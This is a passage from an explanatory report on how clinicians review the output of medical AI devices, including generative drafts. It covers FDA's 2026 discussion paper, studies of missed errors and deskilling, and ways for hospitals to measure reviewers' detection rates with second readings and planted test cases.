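Few AI devices have evidence comparable to MASAI's. In a review of 1,357 devices that FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025, Lunde (2026) found 34 linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients from the start of the study. Results had been posted for 12 devices. Only three had been evaluated on patient-centered outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

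The review may have missed some studies because it relied on links between the devices and entries in ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed. Some devices may also not need such a trial. For software that measures the volume of a heart chamber, for example, it may be enough to show that it is as accurate as an established method. But even if Lunde overlooked ten times as many devices as he found, only about 2% would have evidence on patient outcomes.

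For the other devices, the evidence that human review protects patients is less direct. Better readings should help patients if they improve treatment, but treatment may not improve if doctors would have found the same disease on another slide or if they ignore the result. A large trial of every device would be unrealistic. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women to compare roughly 175 interval cancers, and its final results came almost five years after the first enrollment. A company might update its software several times in that period, so hospitals would still need to monitor how reviewers perform with the current version.

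## Reviewing text written by generative AI

Most of the devices in the tests above give the reviewer one thing to judge, such as a mark on a slide, but generative AI can produce a whole document. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes FDA's definition of generative AI as models that imitate "the structure and characteristics of input data" to create new content, such as text or images. In a hospital, it might draft an X-ray report, a note of a patient's visit or a reply to a patient's message, which a clinician then edits and signs.

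### Why a draft is harder to check than a mark

A draft contains many claims, and any of them can be wrong. Suppose an X-ray report has 12 statements, and the software gets each one wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 11% of reports contain at least one. In 1,000 reports, 120 of the 12,000 statements are wrong. A radiologist who catches 60% of these errors leaves 48. If she also wrongly changes one in every 200 correct statements, she adds about 59 errors, for a total of 107 after her review, compared with 120 before. A false override rate that would be excellent for a yes-or-no finding can therefore undo most of the benefit of her review when each report has a dozen statements.

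The calculation leaves out omissions, which may be harder to catch than false statements. A reviewer who reads a false statement can question it, but if the draft fails to mention a broken rib, nothing in the text prompts her to check the ribs.

A generative model can also produce different text from the same input. A radiologist who uses ordinary detection software may learn that it tends to mistake skin folds for the edge of a collapsed lung. A generative model with the same weakness might describe a collapsed lung as definite for one patient, call it "possible" for the next and leave it out for a third, so she would find the pattern harder to recognize.

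Good writing is no guide to accuracy either. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals evaluated 20 replies to patients, half written by doctors and half by GPT-3.5. They rated the AI's replies as more readable and more empathetic, but the study found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. GPT-3.5 is now very old, but newer models are unlikely to write worse. When a tired colleague writes a clumsy note, a doctor may suspect that the content is careless too. She gets no such warning from AI software, because it writes equally well whether or not it is right.

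### An example: a drafted chest X-ray report

A man in the hospital with heart failure has fluid around his left lung. He had chest X-rays on Monday and Wednesday. The software drafts a five-statement report on Wednesday's X-ray, and a radiologist has to check it.

| Statement in the draft | What the radiologist must do | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| "The heart is enlarged." | Compare the width of the heart with the width of the chest | True |
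| "There is less fluid around the left lung than on Monday." | Open Monday's X-ray and compare the two | False, because there is more fluid |
| "There is no collapsed lung." | Follow the edges of both lungs | True |
| "The tip of the feeding tube is in the stomach." | Follow the tube to its end | True |
| "There are no rib fractures." | Follow each rib | True |
| (No statement) | Search the whole image, including the areas behind the collarbones and the heart | The draft leaves out a small nodule behind the right collarbone |

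She cannot find the false statement by looking only at Wednesday's X-ray, however carefully she looks. It shows some fluid, as she would expect from the draft, and she can see that the amount has grown only by comparing it with Monday's X-ray. If she signs the report, the man's doctors may conclude that his treatment is working and reduce the dose of a drug he needs more of.

To find the nodule, which could be an early cancer, the reviewer has to examine the image as if there were no draft. She could check all five of the draft's statements perfectly and still miss the nodule. Even when she checks the statements about the ribs and the edges of the lungs, which involves looking at much of the image, she is looking for something else.

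The manufacturer could make each error easier to catch. Whenever the draft compares two X-rays, the software could display them side by side. For omissions, the report could have fixed headings, such as "Nodules," that the software must fill in. The software might then wrongly write "none," but the radiologist would at least have a statement to check. However, a report with 20 headings, most of them followed by "none," is tedious to read and easy to skim. Alternatively, the radiologist could enter her own findings in a few words before seeing the draft, and the software could highlight any disagreement. In this example, she would probably enter "nodule" and "more fluid," and both errors would stand out.

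That last arrangement reduces the time saved, and saving time is the main reason to buy the software. Suppose that without a draft she spends 100 seconds examining the images and 80 seconds dictating the report. With a draft, she still spends 100 seconds on the images but only 40 reading and correcting the text, so she saves 40 seconds. If she looks only at the places the draft mentions, which takes 45 seconds, she saves 95 seconds. More than half of that saving comes from examining the images less, but a hospital that measured only reporting time would count all of it as a success.

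An AI-drafted note of a patient's visit can be even harder to verify. The Norwegian Directorate of Health cites an FDA example in which a device that summarizes a clinician's conversation with a patient adds a diagnosis that they never discussed. The clinician would probably notice this if she read the note right after the visit. At the end of a day with 20 patients, she might not remember whether one of them mentioned an allergy that the note leaves out. Replaying the recording of a 15-minute conversation would take her longer than writing the note herself.

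Some errors do not involve false statements. The same systematic review describes a study by Tse and colleagues in which GPT-4 replied to messages sent from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. Parents had written some of these messages. The model recognized a parent's message as coming from someone other than the patient 76% of the time, and it disclosed unrequested confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases. A reply that tells a mother about her daughter's prescription for contraceptives may be accurate, and a doctor who checks only the facts would then approve it.

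### How many errors doctors catch

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested how well primary care doctors review drafted replies to patients. Some drafts in their simulation contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants did not deal adequately with the errors, which suggests the study had only about 20 doctors.

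A detection rate of one third is low. Even if the doctors added no errors, patients would receive two of every three faulty replies without an adequate correction. The rate is also below the 38% at which the reviewer in the first section's example breaks even, though that threshold may not apply here, because a doctor who rewords a correct reply rarely makes it wrong.

The result may be somewhat different in ordinary practice. A doctor who knows a patient well might notice that a draft recommends a drug the patient reacted to last year, while a participant in a simulation has to find this in an unfamiliar record. But participants in a study also have fewer distractions and may suspect that someone is testing them. Drafts could be worth using even if some errors get through, so a hospital would also need to know how often its doctors make mistakes in replies they write themselves.

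*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 on AI-drafted replies. In the pilots with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing before they could be sent. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. Many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden, but objective measurements did not consistently show that they saved time.

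More recent evidence on time is no more favorable. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reports that a Dartmouth-led team analyzed more than 146,000 primary care conversations and concluded in 2026 that drafts may not consistently reduce clinicians' work and could add to their editing. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said the team found that AI can sound like a doctor without being able to think like one.

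Doctors edit almost every draft but still miss most of the errors. One possible explanation is that they mainly correct what they notice on a quick reading, such as a reply that is too long or too formal, and overlook a wrong dose because it doesn't make the text read less smoothly.

Studies of drafted replies often use *edit distance*, which measures how much of the text a clinician changed. In the X-ray example, the radiologist would correct the false statement by changing "less" to "more," which barely increases the edit distance. A doctor who rewrites the greeting and shortens two paragraphs would score much higher without catching an error. A hospital that wants to know whether its reviewers catch errors has to count errors, so someone must establish what the draft should have said.

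### Products that draft radiology reports

Companies are already developing this kind of software for radiology. Of the two products mentioned in the first section, Cognita Chest X-Ray received its Breakthrough designation in March 2026, and Aidoc announced First Read's designation in June. According to Mondaq, the designation does not mean that FDA has cleared or approved either product, so a hospital should not take it as evidence that the drafts are accurate or that radiologists catch the mistakes in them.

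Whether FDA has authorized any generative AI device depends on what counts as one. MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025, as a narrow function that uses a large language model under a clinician's supervision. The two accounts may be compatible because, according to Innolitics, UpDoc converses with the patient but follows a fixed protocol, so the language model does not decide on the treatment.

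### FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about how it should regulate generative AI devices. The paper is neither final nor draft guidance. FDA's introductory web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper does not propose policy changes or tell companies what evidence to submit, and leaves open whether FDA has the legal authority to adopt the ideas. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the approach would almost certainly require changes to the law.

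FDA suggests ranking the risk of each function on two axes. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives a detailed account of them. One axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The other is how independently the software acts, with four positions:

1. It gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
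2. It gives information that directs an action, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care.
3. It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It takes action on its own.

Software can be high on one axis and low on the other. Software that only advises a patient whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high because a wrong answer could be fatal. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. In FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make it less directive. Functions for patients may rank higher than similar functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to check the output.

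Clinician supervision therefore lowers a function's position on the scale. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) interprets the two axes as the probability and the severity of harm, since a wrong output is more likely to cause harm when nobody oversees it. That is reasonable only if the supervisor catches a good share of the errors. Suppose software prepares 10,000 prescriptions, 200 of them wrong. Without a supervisor, all 200 errors would reach patients. A supervisor who catches 90% of them lets 20 through, while one who catches a third, like the doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, lets about 133 through. Both arrangements would have the same position on FDA's axis.

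According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, FDA asks how to treat functions that generalists use instead of specialists, and functions whose users are less able to judge the output. If FDA acts on these questions, how it regulates a supervised device could depend on who supervises it.

It is also unclear how to rank software that drafts X-ray reports. The software only gives the radiologist information, which suggests a low rank. But once she signs the report, other doctors base treatment on it. If she tends to sign drafts with few changes, the software in effect directs their treatment decisions.

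### Testing software like a clinician

FDA's main idea for evaluating these devices before they go on sale is a *competency-based approach*, modeled on how medicine evaluates and credentials clinicians. Medical schools and licensing boards test a doctor's knowledge and reasoning, watch her work under supervision and keep assessing her afterwards. They cannot test her on every case she might meet, and FDA reasons that nobody can test generative AI on every possible input either.

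The approach has two stages before the device goes on sale. In the first, *benchmarking*, the company tests the finished product, not only the general-purpose model inside it, on many simulated tasks. FDA lists ten elements, including whether the device recognizes emergencies, indicates uncertainty, calculates doses correctly, works equally well for different groups of patients and gives consistent answers when someone repeats or rephrases a question. One element, how the device communicates, includes automation bias, so a company might have to consider whether its drafts are worded so confidently that doctors stop checking them.

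The second stage, *clinical confirmation*, tests the device with real patients' data or in realistic encounters. FDA describes five approaches, from least to most rigorous, and would not require the most rigorous for every device. The approaches differ considerably in what they could show about the reviewer.

| Approach | Does it test the review? |
|---|---|
| Running the device on data from past patients | No, because nobody relies on the output |
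| "Shadow" use in a hospital, with the output hidden from the patient's clinicians | No, for the same reason |
| Encounters with actors who play patients | Only if a clinician reviews the output during the encounter |
| Having clinicians judge the device's output on real cases | Not directly, because they act as examiners and not as busy users |
| A prospective study | Yes, if it records both the drafts and the clinicians' changes |

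A company could complete several of these without learning how often radiologists catch its software's mistakes. Not knowing this might be acceptable for a device that acts on its own, but a drafting tool relies on the person who signs the draft to catch its mistakes. The reader studies in the previous section could measure this if researchers scored each statement and omission separately.

FDA also considers how to judge an output that has no single correct version. A company could compare it with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with the performance of a median clinician. The second standard seems too lenient for a draft. If the software is as good as the median radiologist, half of radiologists could write a better report without it, and reading the draft might make their reports worse.

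The comparison with doctors has limits. Examiners can infer much from a few answers because human abilities tend to go together, so a doctor who can manage a rare hormone disorder can almost certainly convert pounds to kilograms. Software may pass the harder test and fail the easier one. A license also makes a doctor answerable for her work, because a board can suspend it and a patient can sue her. A benchmark score does not determine who is answerable for the software's work, one of the questions disputed in the public comments.

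### Who should answer for errors

FDA accepted comments on the paper until October 19, 2026, and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing hospitals and doctors urged FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

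The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight of generative AI. In earlier comments on the White House's AI action plan, it supported apportioning liability appropriately and limiting physicians' liability for AI errors, and warned that concern about liability makes physicians hesitant to adopt the technology. The AMA reports that in June 2026 its delegates adopted policies under which AI should assist physicians and remain under their oversight.

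These positions are compatible but in some tension. If physicians insist on making the final decision, a manufacturer can reasonably ask why they should not be responsible for it. The AMA would probably reply that a physician can be responsible for her own judgment without being responsible for flaws she had no practical way to detect.

Businesses put more emphasis on the drawbacks of regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers, AI developers and healthcare systems, submitted *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports the two axes but wants FDA to refine them, and warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also wants clinician oversight to be central to the rules' design. Manufacturers would benefit from this if FDA then accepted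 less evidence about the software itself.

The division was clearer in an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices after they go on sale. Hospitals and medical groups said that manufacturers should do the monitoring, MedTech Dive reports. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association replied that "locked" models, which do not change on their own, may carry less risk and may not need such monitoring. The device maker Olympus favored using companies' existing quality systems. The argument about locked models is less persuasive for generative AI, because a model that never changes can still describe the same X-ray differently on two occasions. Under FDA's August paper, manufacturers would be responsible for monitoring, with possible roles for clinicians and institutions, according to MedTech Dive.

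The providers are right that manufacturers can see patterns of errors that a single reviewer cannot. If the software often reports that fluid has decreased when it has increased, one radiologist may see the error only twice a year and not recognise it as a pattern. The manufacturer could find the pattern by comparing reports from 50 hospitals, and could correct the error for all of them. But manufacturers do not decide how many reports a radiologist must sign in an hour, and updating the software will not remove the risk that a hospital creates by allowing her only 40 seconds for each.

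Manufacturers may also know less than the providers assume, because many build their products on another company's general-purpose model and have limited information about how that company trained it. FDA therefore raises the idea of a voluntary, confidential file in which the model's developer could describe its training data, known failures and plans for updates. In a passage quoted by Innolitics, FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

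How responsibility is divided also affects how well people do their work. If doctors are responsible for every error, a manufacturer has less reason to fix those that "physician review" is supposed to catch, and a cautious doctor may check so thoroughly that the draft saves no time. Doctors have less reason to check a draft against the source, such as an X-ray, if the manufacturer is fully responsible. A sensible division would probably follow what each party can control. The manufacturer would answer for the software's error rate and for showing that intended users can catch its errors, the hospital for staffing and time, and the doctor for errors that a careful colleague in the same conditions would have caught.

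FDA can put only part of this into effect. It can decide what evidence a manufacturer must provide, but courts decide malpractice claims, mostly under state law. Better evidence could still help the courts. If a reader study showed that careful radiologists miss a certain kind of omission 70% of the time, it would be hard to argue that a radiologist who missed one was negligent. It would also be hard for the manufacturer to claim that her review made the product safe.

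According to Mondaq, Rick Abramson, who directs FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, told STAT that the agency aims to issue formal guidance, both on generative AI in general and on particular topics. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported on November 3, 2026, two weeks after the comment period closed, that FDA still planned to develop a policy.

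## Keeping review effective after a device is in use

A manufacturer tests its device with particular software, patients and reviewers, and all three can change once hospitals start using it. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which opened the monitoring consultation mentioned in the previous section, notes that new clinical practices, patients, data inputs or hospital infrastructure can make a model less accurate, which is called *drift*. It adds that users' behavior can also affect a system in practice. New reviewers replace those who leave, and those who stay may lose practice at working without AI or get used to agreeing with it.

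A hospital that tracks only its final results cannot easily tell these changes apart. In the first section's example, 3.9% of results are wrong after review. If a new scanner raises the device's error rate from 5% to 8%, the share of wrong results rises to 5.0%. It would also rise to 5.0% if the device's error rate stayed at 5% and the reviewer's detection rate fell from 60% to 37%. The hospital would need to call the manufacturer about the scanner, but if the reviewer's detection rate had fallen, it would need to look at training, workload and habits.

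### Do doctors lose the ability to work without AI?

The most direct evidence on this question comes from colonoscopy. Doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and hospitals judge them partly by their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined this rate at four Polish centers that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. After that, the software switched on automatically on some dates and off on others, so the same 19 doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded each center's first 100 colonoscopies after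 the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction, without AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction, without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. There are good reasons to suspect a loss of skill. Each of the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the rate fell at all four centers. The later patients included more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, which should have raised the rate. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. A doctor who waits for the software to draw a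 box may get out of the habit of searching the whole screen.

The row for colonoscopies with AI is also worrying because doctors using the software found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A trial that started after AI was introduced would have compared 25.3% with AI to 22.4% without it, and would have appeared to show that AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some published trials may have overstated AI's benefit in this way. Zhou (2025) replies in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that one would first have to check whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI.

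But other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which left the centers free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate through fatigue or lack of time (*The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The study could not test this because it had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, an omission that Zhou considers important.

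The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors find fewer adenomas in younger people. The analysis grouped patients only as under 60 or as 60 and over, so it may not have removed the whole effect of age. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. The rate also fell most at the two centers where it had been highest. This could partly reflect chance, since an unusually high rate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

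Osmani also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might instead have changed their habits. The difference matters to hospitals because doctors who have lost the skill need to practice it again, while those who have become less attentive on days without AI may recover as soon as the software is gone.

A Norwegian trial supports the more optimistic interpretation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

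| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies, so this is not simply a dispute between rival teams.

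The trial cannot rule out a smaller loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a 24% drop in the odds of finding a polyp. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced group also gained well over a year of experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss. The trial's measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimeters. The Polish doctors found a steady number of advanced adenomas, which might suggest that they mainly missed tiny ones. If so, the Norwegian trial would not have detected the same problem.

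A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analyzed 4,712 patients at a single center that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The Polish doctors had worked both with and without AI for three months. The Japanese doctors did much the same for three years, yet their detection rate without AI did not decline. They may have improved with practice, which would offset a loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even report that trainees had better results in later colonoscopies after training with AI, but they followed only six doctors.

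Together, the studies make a temporary change in habits more plausible than a lasting loss of skill, but they differ too much to be conclusive. There is even less evidence outside colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. Researchers in that study could see how doctors performed on their own because the centers had days without AI. A hospital that never switches its software off would not notice a decline until the software failed.

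### Why an override rate says little

Most hospitals could more easily count how often reviewers change the software's output. This *override rate* is cheap to collect, since the software can log every change, but it mixes good decisions with bad ones. In the notation of the first section, it equals

*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The left-hand term counts the errors reviewers catch, and the right-hand term counts the correct outputs they wrongly change. Very different reviewers can therefore have the same override rate. The three reviewers below each review 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong, and override 5% of the outputs.

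| Reviewer | Wrong outputs changed (of 500) | Correct outputs changed (of 9,500) | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| Catches 60% of errors | 300 | 200 (2.1%) | 4% |
| Catches no errors | 0 | 500 (5.3%) | 10% |

All three reviewers would satisfy a manager who expected them to override about as many outputs as the software gets wrong, even though the last reviewer doubles the number of wrong results.

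Changes in the override rate over time are also hard to interpret. If the rate falls from 5% to 3% over a year, the manufacturer may have improved the software, or the reviewers may have stopped checking its outputs. Setting a target would make the rate even harder to interpret, because a reviewer who has to override 5% of outputs can do so by changing some at random.

A low override rate is still a useful warning sign. Reviewers cannot catch more errors than outputs they change, so if the software errs in 5% of cases and a reviewer overrides only 1%, the reviewer catches at most 20% of the errors. To calculate this limit, the hospital needs a current estimate of the software's error rate from its own patients, because the figure on the label may be out of date.

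### Finding out what reviewers catch

To measure the detection rate, the hospital has to know which outputs were wrong, including those the reviewer accepted. It can have colleagues reread a sample of cases, wait for later outcomes, or plant cases with known answers.

A second clinician can read some of the cases without seeing the software's output or the reviewer's decision. Laboratories already do something similar in cervical screening when they re-examine some negative slides. The sample must include accepted outputs, because they include the errors the reviewer missed.

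For example, the hospital asks a colleague of the reviewer in the middle row of the table to reread all 500 overrides, and the colleague finds that 300 were right. The colleague also rereads a random 1,000 of the 9,500 accepted outputs and finds 21 errors, which suggests about 200 among all 9,500. The detection rate is then about 300 out of 500, or 60%, and the false override rate is about 2.1%. This estimate took 1,500 extra readings, and because it depends on only 21 missed errors, the true detection rate could be between about 50% and 71%.

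Second readers also miss errors. If the colleague found only half of the errors that the reviewer had missed, the hospital would estimate a detection rate of 75% instead of the true 60%. The two clinicians are especially likely to miss the same errors if they trained together or the errors are hard to see.

A biopsy, an operation or the patient's later illness can reveal an error that both clinicians missed, as interval cancers can in screening. But outcomes are slow to emerge. By the time enough cancers have appeared, the hospital may have different software and reviewers. Outcome data are also incomplete, because patients with a negative result often have no further tests.

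A quicker measure can mislead if it does not reflect the outcome that matters. Henry and East (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers without AI but only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial polyps, so that the adenoma detection rate rises while doctors miss dangerous growths. Okumura answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimeters, so doctors were unlikely to need AI to see them. He thinks a difference between the two groups of patients is a more likely explanation. Both sides agree that nobody yet knows whether finding more adenomas with AI prevents cancers.

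The hospital can also plant cases with known answers, including wrong AI outputs, among a reviewer's ordinary work. This is the most direct way to measure the detection rate, and it works even when the software rarely errs. If one output in 200 is wrong, the hospital would have to reread about 16,200 outputs to find 81 errors, but it could plant 81 wrong outputs instead.

That number is a reasonable minimum. If the true detection rate is *d* and the hospital wants to estimate it to within a margin *m* at 95% confidence, the number of planted errors it needs is about

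1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*) / *m*²

A hospital needs about 81 answers from reviewers (1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1²) to estimate a detection rate of 70% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. A margin of 5 points would take 323. The formula assumes that the answers are independent, so a hospital that shows the same few errors to everyone would need more.

A single reviewer who checks 50 cases a day, with one planted error in every 100 cases, would need 162 working days to see 81 planted errors. A team of ten could see that many in a little over three weeks, but the hospital would then know only the team's average. If nine reviewers catch 75% of errors and the tenth catches 25%, the average is still 70%.

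The hospital needs correct AI outputs to measure the false override rate, which is how often reviewers override a correct output, because planted errors cannot measure it. If the rate is about 2%, estimating it to within one percentage point would take about 750 correct outputs. The hospital can plant some of these too, or use ordinary cases in which a second reader has confirmed the AI output.

The measured detection rate depends strongly on which errors the hospital plants. Reviewers will do well if it plants only obvious mistakes, such as a report that describes the wrong leg. The software's own past errors are more realistic, but the hospital knows only those that someone eventually noticed, which may be the easier ones to spot. As in a reader study, extra errors may also make reviewers more alert. If the software errs in one output in 200 and the hospital plants an error in one in 100,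 reviewers see three times as many errors as before. If this makes them more alert, the measured rate would overstate how many errors reviewers catch when none are planted, though a department that keeps planting errors would benefit from the extra alertness.

### Using planted cases safely

Airport security offers a precedent in a method called *threat image projection*. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or other threat into the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. This gives supervisors a record of what each screener detects and lets screeners practice recognizing threats they might otherwise never see. The screener can look at the bag again without the inserted picture before the passenger leaves.

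A mistake in a hospital is harder to contain. If a radiologist signs a planted report and it enters a patient's record, another doctor may prescribe treatment before anyone notices. A hospital that plants cases in ordinary work would need at least these safeguards:

- The cases come from an archive and carry invented names, so no current patient depends on the answer.
- The system blocks planted cases from medical records, bills and messages to other doctors, even after the reviewer signs them.
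- The reviewer learns immediately after each decision that the case was a test, and sees any error that he or she missed.
- The system stops adding planted cases when urgent patients are waiting.
- Someone other than the reviewers keeps a list of the planted cases and checks that none has reached a patient's record.

Reviewers should also know that the hospital plants cases, though not which ones they are. If the hospital punishes individual misses, reviewers may protect themselves by overriding any output they doubt, including correct ones.

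Planting an error in the output for a current patient would be more realistic but much more dangerous, because a missed error could harm that patient. Some tasks do not suit planted cases. A hospital cannot insert a polyp into a live colonoscopy, so it would have to test doctors on recorded video. The doctors would know they were being tested, and they would not have to steer the instrument while searching.

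Planted cases also take time. At one in 100, they add about 1% to a reviewer's workload, and somebody has to choose them and keep them up to date. This extra work seems reasonable for a device whose safety depends on its reviewer, but it is harder to justify for software that drafts appointment letters.

### Who is expected to monitor reviewers

Companies and hospitals disagree about who should monitor AI devices, and few official publications on the subject since 2025 require either of them to measure how well people review the output.

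In its 2025 request, FDA observed that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing conditions. It asked how companies and hospitals monitor performance, what prompts them to investigate further, and how they balance human experts with automated monitoring. It also asked how the way people use a device affects its performance over time, and which design features, training or communication best keep use safe as systems change.

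A company could answer these questions with detection rates from planted cases, but FDA did not specifically ask for such rates, and responding was voluntary. The request states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The comment period closed on December 1, 2025.

The main US text for hospitals is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). The Joint Commission is a nonprofit that accredits healthcare organizations, and CHAI's members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies. In CHAI's announcement (2025), the Joint Commission's president, Jonathan Perlin, described the text as guidance for organizations to "self-govern with AI." *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues for the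 law firm Fenwick, explains that the guidance is voluntary and nonbinding.

The guidance advises hospitals to monitor AI tools after installing them, and to check those that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork. It recommends that hospitals regularly test the tool's performance, compare its outputs with known values, make sure its data are current, assess relevant outcomes, set up a dashboard, and report continuing errors to their leaders and the vendor. During contract negotiations, hospitals should also decide who will do the monitoring.

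Nearly all of this advice concerns the tool. A hospital could follow it closely, find that its software still errs in 5% of cases, and not know whether its doctors catch most of those errors or almost none. The item on outcomes could include a check on reviewers, but a hospital would have to choose to add one. The guidance also covers education, which *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) summarizes as role-specific training for clinicians and staff, with documentation for each tool. As with initial credentials, a training record does not show how well someone reviews outputs a year later.

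Joint Commission and CHAI also recommend that hospitals confidentially report safety events involving AI to an independent organization that can look for patterns across hospitals. Their examples include unsafe recommendations and a sharp drop in performance after an update. Such reports could show that many hospitals have had the same error, but they cannot show what share of errors reviewers catch, because reviewers cannot report errors they do not notice.

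In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a certification based on this work, according to Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026). It is also voluntary and covers five areas, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use of AI Healthcare Certification*: governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, and transparency and training. It does not certify individual AI products. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health announced in *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) that the New Jersey network was the first to earn the certification. The certification recognizes a hospital's policies, safeguards and monitoring processes, but does not measure how many errors its doctors catch.

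An accreditor could go further by asking for that measurement. For each device that relies on a reviewer, the hospital would report the latest detection rate and false override rate, how uncertain they are, and which staff they cover. It would measure both rates again after a major software update, a change of equipment or high staff turnover. It would also decide in advance what result would make it act, such as a detection rate below the break-even level described in the first section.

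Small hospitals would find this difficult without help. A hospital that reviews 20 outputs a day and plants one error in 100 would need more than a year and a half of working days to collect 81 answers. Manufacturers could make this easier by building planted cases into their software and combining the results from many hospitals. They would then learn which errors reviewers miss most often, and could change the display or the algorithm. But a small hospital with three doctors could not assume that they perform like the average, so it would still need some of their cases read again.

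## Review of AI output in drug manufacturing and safety reporting

In drug manufacturing and safety reporting, the person who reviews AI output usually works for the company that FDA regulates. FDA's inspectors can visit the reviewer's workplace, read the training records and examine the documents the reviewer has approved. Clinicians who review the output of AI devices rarely work for the device's manufacturer, and FDA's inspectors have no such routine access to most of them.

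### The quality unit

US drug manufacturers must follow regulations on current good manufacturing practice. One, 21 CFR 211.22, gives a company's *quality unit* authority over production. The unit reviews the records of each batch before the company releases it. It must also approve or reject all procedures and specifications that affect the drug's quality, according to the passage quoted in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, a note by the law firm AGG. Another regulation, 21 CFR 211.25, requires staff to have education, training and experience suited to their jobs.

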